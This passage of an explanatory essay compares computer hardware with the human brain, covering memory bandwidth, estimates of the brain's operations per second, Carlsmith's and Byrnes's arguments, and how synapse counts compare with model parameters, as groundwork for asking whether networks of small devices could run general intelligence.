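# Computing hardware, the human brain, and whether networks of small devices could support general intelligence

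## What is being compared when a computer is set beside a brain?

A brain and a computer both take in information, store some of it and transform it. People have tried to compare the two on one scale since at least 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann estimated the brain's processing rate in bits per second. A comparison can cover speed, memory, connections or power, and a machine that outperforms the brain on one measure may do much worse on another.

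The largest AI systems run in data centres, which pack thousands of specialised chips into one building, but there are also billions of phones, home computers, consumer graphics cards and sensors. If a brain's worth of computing is finite, and perhaps modest, enough of these small devices might supply it. Whether they could depends on which quantities we count and what we want the devices to do together.

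### Neurons and parameters

A neuron is a cell that sends and receives signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons. If these signals push the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down a long fibre called the axon. The far end of the axon meets other cells at synapses, which are junctions with a very thin gap. An arriving spike can release chemicals into the gap that raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. The size of that effect is the synapse's weight, and it changes with past activity in both cells. This account comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than thirty experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He adds that the account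 leaves out the chemicals that neurons release to drift across whole groups of cells, the current that some neurons pass directly to each other, and the non-neuronal cells called glia, which may do some of the brain's work.

The standard count for the human brain is about 86 billion neurons. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, some 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. The total is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four male brains that one team measured in 2009, and calculated that four data points support an average between 73 and 99 billion. For five female brains, which Roberto Lent's group measured with the same technique, the range is 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, still defends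 the usual figure and stresses how hard post-mortem work on human brains is. This uncertainty matters little for a comparison with computers. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 1.6, whereas the estimates that Carlsmith finds plausible for the speed of a computer able to match the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second (a one followed by 13 or by 17 zeros), a factor of ten thousand.

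An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a procedure for combining them with an input. During training, a computer runs the model on a vast number of examples, measures the error each time and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Inference is the use of the trained model to turn an input into an output, normally with the parameters fixed. A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

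### Why one number cannot describe a computer

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine completes each second. A diner who takes ten seconds to work out a 12.5 per cent tip, which requires one multiplication, calculates at a tenth of a FLOP/s. Manufacturers usually quote a peak rate, which a chip reaches only if nothing slows it down. The figure also depends on precision, meaning how many bits each number occupies. A chip typically performs far more 16-bit operations per second than 64-bit ones.

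Memory capacity is the amount of data a machine can hold. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second, like the litres per minute that come out of a tap. Latency is the delay before anything arrives, like the wait for the water to run hot. A connection can have high bandwidth and still have high latency. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares a stack of the fast memory that AI chips use with a stack of a proposed flash memory. Both would deliver about 1,638 gigabytes per second, but the flash would take thousands of nanoseconds to respond, while the fast memory would take 10 to 100.

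These quantities matter together because a conventional computer keeps its data in one place and does its arithmetic in another. If data arrive too slowly, the arithmetic units wait. Engineers express the limit with what they call the roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use to compare chips of very different design:

achievable FLOP/s ≤ the smaller of P and B × I

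P is the chip's peak rate, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the program performs on each byte it fetches.

A language model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits, or two bytes, each fills 16 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, the chip must fetch every parameter and do roughly two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic intensity I is about one operation per byte. Ma and Patterson list 51 gigabytes per second for a 16-gigabyte module of the low-power memory used in phones and thin laptops. That module can supply data for at most 51 billion operations per second, enough for about three tokens per second. A processor with a peak of 10¹³ FLOP/s at 16 bits would sit idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and replacing it with one twice as fast would not produce tokens any faster. One stack of the fast memory,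 attached to the same processor, would allow about a hundred tokens per second. Data centres ease the problem by serving many users at once, so that they can use each parameter for several answers every time they fetch it, but this is rarely possible on a phone with a single owner.

Peak FLOP/s has become a worse guide to actual performance over time because it has grown faster than the rate at which chips can move data. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit FLOP/s of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over twenty years, peak compute rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold.

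Unlike an ordinary computer, the brain keeps long-term memory and computation in the same place. Adam Marblestone, one of Carlsmith's advisers, suggested that a computer might incur a significant overhead from separating them. Limited memory has already hampered brain simulation. Eugene Izhikevich could not store the roughly 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in his simulated brain, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's FLOP/s figures assume a machine with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, and he warns readers not to infer from them which actual computers could do a person's work.

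### Hardware that suffices, training, and software

Someone who asks whether computers have caught up with the brain may want to know what hardware would be enough to run a system as able as a person, what it would take to train one, or whether anyone has the right software. The answers to these questions can differ enormously, and people arguing about brains and computers often switch from one question to another.

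Carlsmith looks for a rate of computation that would be enough for a computer to do any task a human brain can do, where each task has a stated input, output and deadline. Examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. The deadline turns an amount of work into a required speed. He considers only inputs and outputs, not consciousness.

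"Enough" is also a weaker notion than "equivalent". Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to build a bridge and has one old bridge to study. If the old bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, though a smaller number might also be enough. If it is steel, the number of bricks it equals is undefined until someone explains what the number is for. "The FLOP/s of the brain" is unclear in the same way, because it might mean the speed needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, by methods that resemble the brain's, or with a system that engineers could realistically find.

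Training a model takes far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier, which needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A model that takes more computation to train does not always take more to run. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, which occupy 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each; Patel and Singh put its training at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B, a later model from Meta, is the same size as the model in the example above and needs only 16 gigabytes. But Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, and the usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than double GPT-3's total. A well-equipped home computer can run Llama 3 8B, but a single V100, a data-centre chip that Carlsmith rates at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would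 need about 230 years of continuous operation to train it, even if the chip's memory were large enough.

Comparing hardware also leaves out software. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. A phone could easily store its wiring map, which biologists have had since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. The wiring map does not show how strong each connection is or how each cell responds. Better measurements might not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied analogues of standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, whose every part they could observe and manipulate. The methods revealed interesting structure but did not produce a meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

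Training gets around some of this by using computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand, but it does not guarantee the software people want. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports an April 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems still unsolved. None of these is clearly due to a shortage of chips, though more computation may help with them.

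### What counts as general-purpose intelligence

General-purpose intelligence means the ability to learn and perform most of the cognitive tasks that people can, rather than one trained speciality. It is more often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and researchers test for it in different ways. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. It scores ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5, a leading model at the time but since overtaken, scored 57 per cent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI's charter bases its test on economically valuable work, while the researcher François Chollet bases his on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

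*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of general intelligence by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them, and by how wide a range of tasks it must cover. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the word "general", because they argue that people are specialists in what evolution required of them. Even the best human chess player, for example, is poor by the standard of chess programs. Hassabis has replied that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data. That seems right, but human ability can still serve as the standard when computers are compared with human brains.

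Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a performance-based definition but not under three others, and it could not be settled under the economic one without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. On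 ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard connecting software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

If a system only has to perform tasks, a data centre can train it once and small devices such as phones can run the result. But if it must keep learning as a person does, the devices may have to do some of the training themselves.

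### What "a network of small devices" can mean

A million phones have the same total FLOP/s whether or not they are working on a shared task, so we can't tell much from that total alone about what they could achieve.

Plain connection means that devices can exchange messages, as most phones already can over the internet. Each device still runs its own programs, and nothing combines their computing power for a shared task. The idea that intelligence might emerge from interconnection alone concerns networks of this kind.

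Engineers can also spread one model over many devices. GPT-3's parameters would fill twenty-two machines with 16 gigabytes of memory each, and no machine could produce a token alone. Each would do part of the calculation and pass its results to the next, and the whole sequence would repeat for every token. Ma and Patterson describe this pattern among chips inside a data centre, where the messages are small and frequent, so latency matters more than bandwidth. Delays are far longer over the internet. Training one model across many devices requires larger messages, because the machines must repeatedly synchronise changes to billions of parameters.

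Separate models that cooperate place much lighter demands on the network. Each device runs a complete model and sends the others finished pieces of work, such as a question, a draft, or a correction to another model's draft. A few kilobytes of text are often enough, and a delay of a second is tolerable. However, each model has to fit in its own device's memory, so what the network could do would depend on how well many small models can divide up a problem that is too hard for any one of them.

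## How many operations per second does the human brain perform?

Whether a network of small devices could perform the brain's tasks depends first on how much computation those tasks require. The brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so researchers estimate the FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same tasks. In *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the research group AI Impacts collects published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. The group says that it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015, and that some of the figures do not look credible.

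Carlsmith looked for a narrower answer and tried four methods, which lead to these figures for the whole brain:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | How often the brain's cells signal, and the cost of imitating each signal | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from the retina | Programs that do part of the retina's work | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | A program that classifies images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
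| Limit | The brain's energy supply | A ceiling of 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

He trusts the mechanistic method most, and it shows most clearly where the experts disagree.

### Counting spikes at synapses

A neuron is full of chemistry, and a simulation could spend almost any amount of computing power on it. Carlsmith's shortcut is that events inside a cell can matter to a task only if they change the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that turned the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones could take the cell's place, even if it left out nearly everything else. Most of the estimate then comes down to one multiplication:

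FLOP/s = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The low values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³, and the high values give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷. The number of synapses and the spike rate each account for a factor of ten in that gap, and the number of operations per spike accounts for the remaining factor of a hundred.

The range for synapses follows from a textbook figure of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Synapses are hard to count because they are a few hundred nanometres across, show up only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) uses a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for the bottom of Carlsmith's range. He says the higher figure comes partly from rounding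 up several numbers at once, and partly from assuming that every neuron has thousands of synapses, as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex do. He seems to be right about that, because about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and most of those are tiny granule cells with comparatively few synapses.

Many older estimates assumed that neurons spike about 100 times per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain does not have enough energy to sustain that rate as an average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex's energy supply could support an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 if he chose every uncertain value to minimize the energy used per spike. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Neuroscientists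 who measure spikes directly tend to expect higher rates, possibly because their electrodes pick up the most active cells. Of the experts Carlsmith consulted, Anthony Zador used an average of 1 per second and Konrad Kording about 10. If Kording is right, the top of the range rises to 10¹⁸.

The number of operations needed per spike is the least certain factor. In the simplest account, a spike changes the voltage of the receiving cell by an amount equal to the synapse's weight, which a computer can imitate with one addition. One study put the information in a synapse's strength at 4.7 bits or more, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. But the channels in the receiving cell open and close over some 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that imitating the shape of that response takes 40 FLOP. Chemical release is also partly random. Carlsmith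 thinks a program could imitate the randomness with little computation, whereas the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain uses it in complicated ways. The upper figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's estimate and leaves some margin for unforeseen complexity.

These estimates count operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which at these firing rates happens once a second or less. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every step of simulated time. With one-millisecond steps, that takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one operation per update. Carlsmith sees no need to count operations for an inactive synapse, but he concedes that this choice is "doing a lot of work" in his estimate.

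The multiplication also leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. This may not be negligible, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because a program may have to check each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second. If the simple threshold rule of artificial neural networks is good enough, and the program applies it a hundred times a second, 10¹¹ neurons need 10¹³ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents that produce a spike, take about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Izhikevich's model, which he says reproduces the known firing patterns of real neurons, needs only 13 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, which would bring the total to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider the Hodgkin-Huxley equations more than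 the brain's tasks require.

He is less sure about learning. A common model, in which a synapse changes according to the activity of the cells on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. If the brain learns by something like the procedure that trains artificial networks, learning roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Other changes are slow enough to require little computation. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small protrusions that carry many synapses appeared and disappeared over two weeks. So 1 to 100 FLOP per spike seems to cover learning too, unless the brain adjusts something more numerous than synapses. Kording suspects that it adjusts ion channels, the pores through which current enters the cell.

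The brain's other kinds of signal probably add few operations. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if imitating each one took as many operations as imitating a neuron, the total would roughly double. They probably take fewer, since one study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Neuropeptides, a type of chemical that drifts between cells, work slowly, and a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of them.

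### Whether one neuron is already a complex computer

A neuron does more than add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold, which is all this section has assumed so far. Inputs that arrive on the same branch of a dendrite can strengthen or weaken each other, and the branch can produce spikes of its own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. If every neuron is itself a small network, one operation per spike could be far too low an estimate.

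David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London quantified this in a study released as a preprint and published in 2021. They fed random spikes to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, then trained artificial networks of different sizes to predict the model neuron's behaviour millisecond by millisecond. In the preprint, which Carlsmith discusses, the network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 channels each. It explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage at the cell body. Its spike predictions scored 0.99 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

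Beniaguev and his colleagues also traced the difficulty to one component, the NMDA receptor. These receptors are channels that stay open for a relatively long time and whose current depends on the local voltage, so inputs that arrive at different moments can affect one another. When the researchers removed this effect from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could predict its behaviour.

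The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per simulated millisecond. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Carlsmith finds the result interesting but gives it little weight. The researchers describe their network as an upper bound and think a smaller one may exist. They also required their network to predict exact spike times and voltages, while Carlsmith suspects that in many parts of the brain only the average rate of firing matters. The size of the network needed can depend heavily on what it has to predict. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a network of only two layers to capture 94 per cent of the variance in the output of another detailed model of a pyramidal cell. And even if predicting a neuron requires a large network, the neuron may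 not be able to do everything the network can. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but nobody could use the hurricane for the supercomputer's other tasks. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith on technical questions, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

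Dario Amodei, another of his advisers, suggested a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation, based on their branching shape. If each addition counts as 1 FLOP and each threshold as 10, a neuron with 1,000 inputs uses 1,010 FLOPs. Suppose the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own threshold, and the cell body adds the ten results and applies a final threshold. The neuron can then do more interesting things, but the total rises only to 1,120 FLOPs. Each input belongs to one branch, so there can never be more branches than inputs, and the total can rise at most about elevenfold. In a layered artificial network, by contrast, every unit can receive signals from all the units in the layer below, so extra layers add much more computation.

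Carlsmith points out a gap in this argument. It compares the operations needed for a single step of simulated time, while his main estimate counts operations only when a spike arrives. If a program had to recalculate every branch every millisecond, the total could grow by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, depending on the number of branches per neuron.

Some evidence that fine detail can be unimportant comes from a circuit of about thirty neurons that rhythmically drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified, three-cell model of part of this circuit, and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. Eve Marder, who has long studied it, cautions that the real circuit can also change smoothly from one mode of operation to another, which most models fail to do.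 The single-neuron study therefore shows that copying a cell exactly may take a lot of computation, but not how exact a copy the brain's tasks would need. Carlsmith regards dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method avoids these questions about cells by starting with a part of the brain whose function is known, usually the retina. This thin sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye processes images before sending them on through about a million nerve fibres.

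The roboticist Hans Moravec treated the retina as a detector of edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, one such detection took a program about 100 calculations. People cannot tell separate images apart when more than about ten arrive each second, so he allowed ten detections per second for each fibre:

10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

He took the brain to be about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, rounded this to 100,000, and got 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

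Both steps are open to question. The retina does more than Moravec allowed for. It can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, and adjust to large changes in brightness. Scaling by mass is also debatable. Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4 grams, which would reduce the scaling factor to about 4,000. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, prefers to scale by the number of neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, which makes them a poor unit for the rest of the brain. Depending on the measure, the factor is between a thousand and a million, so Moravec's estimate for the retina implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain.

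More recent models of the retina give much higher figures. One group trained a three-layer network to predict how cells in a salamander's retina respond to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. Carlsmith estimates that this network and a similar one trained on primate cells would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole human retina, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. But most of the computation is in the network's first layer, which many cells could share. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell if 5 to 15 cells share it, but only about 10⁷ if 2,500 do. Nobody has built one for a million cells, so the right figure is unknown.

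Another estimate starts from the visual cortex, because programs can now sort photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as people do. Carlsmith's shorter account of his work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), uses a classifier that needs 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. For his middle estimate, he assumes that the brain devotes 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of its capacity to this kind of task, and that full human performance would take a hundred times the classifier's computation, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls both assumptions "very made-up", which is fair, since people also use the visual cortex to guide movement, judge depth and work out what matters in a scene. The calculation is still slightly informative, because an answer well above 10¹⁷ requires assumptions that look extreme, such as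 that the classifier does only a thousandth of the work done by 1 per cent of the first visual area.

### What the energy supply allows

Physics might provide a ceiling that does not depend on neuroscience at all. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of energy as heat:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

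Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. If a computer adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, nobody can recover the original two numbers from it. If every FLOP erased just one bit, an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If each erased eight bits, it could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and with today's multiplier circuits, about 10¹⁹.

Landauer's principle bounds the brain's computation only loosely. The brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, and in theory a machine can carry out arbitrarily complicated computations while erasing very few bits. So the principle does not strictly rule out a brain whose work would take an ordinary computer more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. In practice, though, the brain seems to use far more energy than the limit requires. One estimate from 1998 found that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. One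 reason, according to Byrnes, is that a long axon spends energy along its whole length to carry a spike, which only moves a bit from one place to another and computes nothing. Most of the experts' confidence that the true requirement is far below 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s comes from such arguments about the brain's hardware, more than from Landauer's principle itself.

### What the brain's communication suggests

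Grace, writing for AI Impacts, proposed comparing brains and computers by how fast they communicate internally, because large computers often wait for data and the brain spends much of its energy on sending signals. Her measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS), comes from a benchmark in which a computer searches a large graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges. In the brain, the neurons are the points, the synapses are the edges, and a spike that crosses a synapse traverses an edge. Grace multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The record at the time, held by the Sequoia supercomputer, was 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, so by this estimate the brain was between roughly as fast as Sequoia and about thirty times faster.

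To convert this into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found that they had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is close to Carlsmith's range but does little to confirm it. Grace multiplied the number of synapses by the spike rate, as the mechanistic method also does, and the conversion counts every spike as 500 to 600 FLOP only because supercomputer designers chose that ratio. AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have a similar one. Christiano made his own rough estimate of the brain's communication capacity and thought it looked no better than that of a single V100 chip, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

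### Where Carlsmith comes down

Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a computer to match the brain at its tasks. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at below 10 per cent.

Carlsmith's "more likely than not" is compatible with an almost even chance that 10¹⁵ is too little, and his two thresholds are a factor of a million apart. He also acknowledges that his evidence may be biased, because the experts who agreed to talk to him were not a representative sample and the way he found them may have favoured people who expect low requirements. Even so, he finds the reasons for going below his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ stronger than the reasons for going above it. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to do one job reliably. In one analysis, the activity of local networks of several thousand neurons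 varied along only about ten dimensions. A computer that could track those ten quantities directly would not need to imitate the thousands of cells.

### Why copying a brain costs more than matching it

In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for emulation, which means reproducing a brain's workings closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. Their figures are much higher, and people often mistake them for answers to the same question. AI Impacts reports their estimates as 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a simulation that also follows the electrical state within each cell, and 10²⁵ for one that includes the cell's chemistry. Participants in a workshop on emulation considered these three levels of detail the most plausible. Sandberg and Bostrom's full list runs from 10¹⁵, for a model that represents populations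 of neurons, to 10⁴³, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

A computer chip illustrates why copying takes so much computation. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second, and delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. Most of the transistors carry out the small steps within each multiplication, and another machine can multiply without copying those steps.

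Programmers also need far more computing power to imitate an old machine in detail than the machine itself had. One group simulated the 6502, a 1970s processor, transistor by transistor. The original ran at about a million cycles per second, and the simulation managed about a thousand, on a computer with a clock a thousand times faster than the original's. In December 2025, Byrnes added to his essay the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that generally ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times as fast. But in the 1990s people were already playing the same games on 25-megahertz computers, with emulators that ignored some of the console's details and needed patches for certain games.

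Players could tell immediately when a video game emulator had left out something important, because the game looked wrong. Neuroscientists usually can't check a brain simulation this way, because nobody knows what most brain circuits do. They may therefore simulate far more than they need to, or leave out an essential detail. Brain emulation takes a lot of computation because it is meant to work without that knowledge, and estimates for it are a poor guide to what a system would need if its designers understood the task.

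### The case for 10¹⁴ or less

Byrnes starts from the mechanistic method and chooses the low estimate at nearly every step. He assumes 10¹⁴ synapses and a rate closer to 0.1 spikes per second than to 1, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses each second. He counts one FLOP for each. He supports this with a proposal that the dendrites of pyramidal cells perform "basically just some ANDs and ORs", which could require far less than one FLOP per spike, though he strongly suspects that dendrites do other things as well.

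He then argues that even this estimate is too high, because it counts the operations needed to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which is slower by orders of magnitude. Similarly, someone who understood how the brain learns could write the same procedure directly for a silicon chip. Byrnes would divide the estimate by perhaps 100 for this reason, though he says he offers no justification for that number. His conclusion doesn't need the reduction, since 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes at one FLOP each already come to 10¹⁴ or less. It depends much more on how many FLOP each spike takes. If Sarpeshkar is right that each takes about 50 FLOP, including 10 for learning, the top of Byrnes's range becomes 5 × 10¹⁵.

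He does not expect engineers to find a design vastly better than the brain's. He thinks they could save about a factor of two by leaving out functions such as smell, which contribute nothing to science or engineering. His figure applies about three years after it becomes widely known how to build a system that can do science as well as John von Neumann, when people have had time to make it efficient.

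When Byrnes wrote, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI on a par with humans, five years after its first demonstration, which is three thousand times his figure. He suspected that they were extrapolating from the AI systems of the day and assuming no important improvements in method. His main doubt about his own estimate is related. The brain may rely on some principle that saves an enormous amount of computation, and AI researchers may fail to find it and use larger machines instead. In that case the requirement would depend on how inefficient human-written software is, which measurements of neurons would not reveal.

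## How much does the brain store, and is a synapse like a model parameter?

A computer fast enough to do the brain's tasks would also need memory for whatever the brain has learned. Most estimates of that memory begin with synapses, because learning changes their strength. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain also keeps memories elsewhere, for example in gene activity inside its cells. People often compare the number of synapses with the number of parameters in an AI model, and conclude either that models are still far too small or that they will soon be large enough.

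### Synapses and parameters by number

Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and the true number is probably closer to the lower figure. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. The brain therefore has about 95 synapses for each of the model's parameters if it has 10¹⁴ synapses, or about 950 if it has 10¹⁵.

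Mistral Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, and the brain has about 2,000 synapses for each of those active parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, an architecture that divides many of the parameters into groups, called experts, and selects a few groups for each token. A smaller model, Mistral Small 4, has 128 experts, four of which are active at a time. Mistral Large 4 replaces a model with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, described in Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025).

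| Model | Total parameters | Synapses per parameter | Active parameters | Synapses per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 570 | 175 billion | 570 |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | 675 billion | 150 | 41 billion | 2,400 |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1.05 trillion | 95 | 49 billion | 2,000 |

These ratios assume 10¹⁴ synapses. The ratio to total parameters is the fairer comparison, because 10¹⁴ counts all synapses, including idle ones. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, only 1 to 10 per cent receive one in any tenth of a second. Similarly, Mistral Large 4 uses about 5 per cent of its parameters for a token. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives everyday evidence that most of a person's memories are dormant at any moment. For example, someone may not notice that a painting resembles a silly drawing from their schooldays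 until a friend mentions the drawing.

Most companies that do not release their frontier models' parameters also do not publish how many there are, so outsiders cannot work out the ratio for most of the strongest models.

### The case for the comparison, and the case against it

In an artificial neural network, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters and adds up the results. A large parameter gives an input more influence, and a negative one makes the input suppress the unit. A synapse's weight does much the same for an arriving spike. Both are connection strengths that can be adjusted, parameters by training and synapses by experience, and both hold at least part of what the system has learned.

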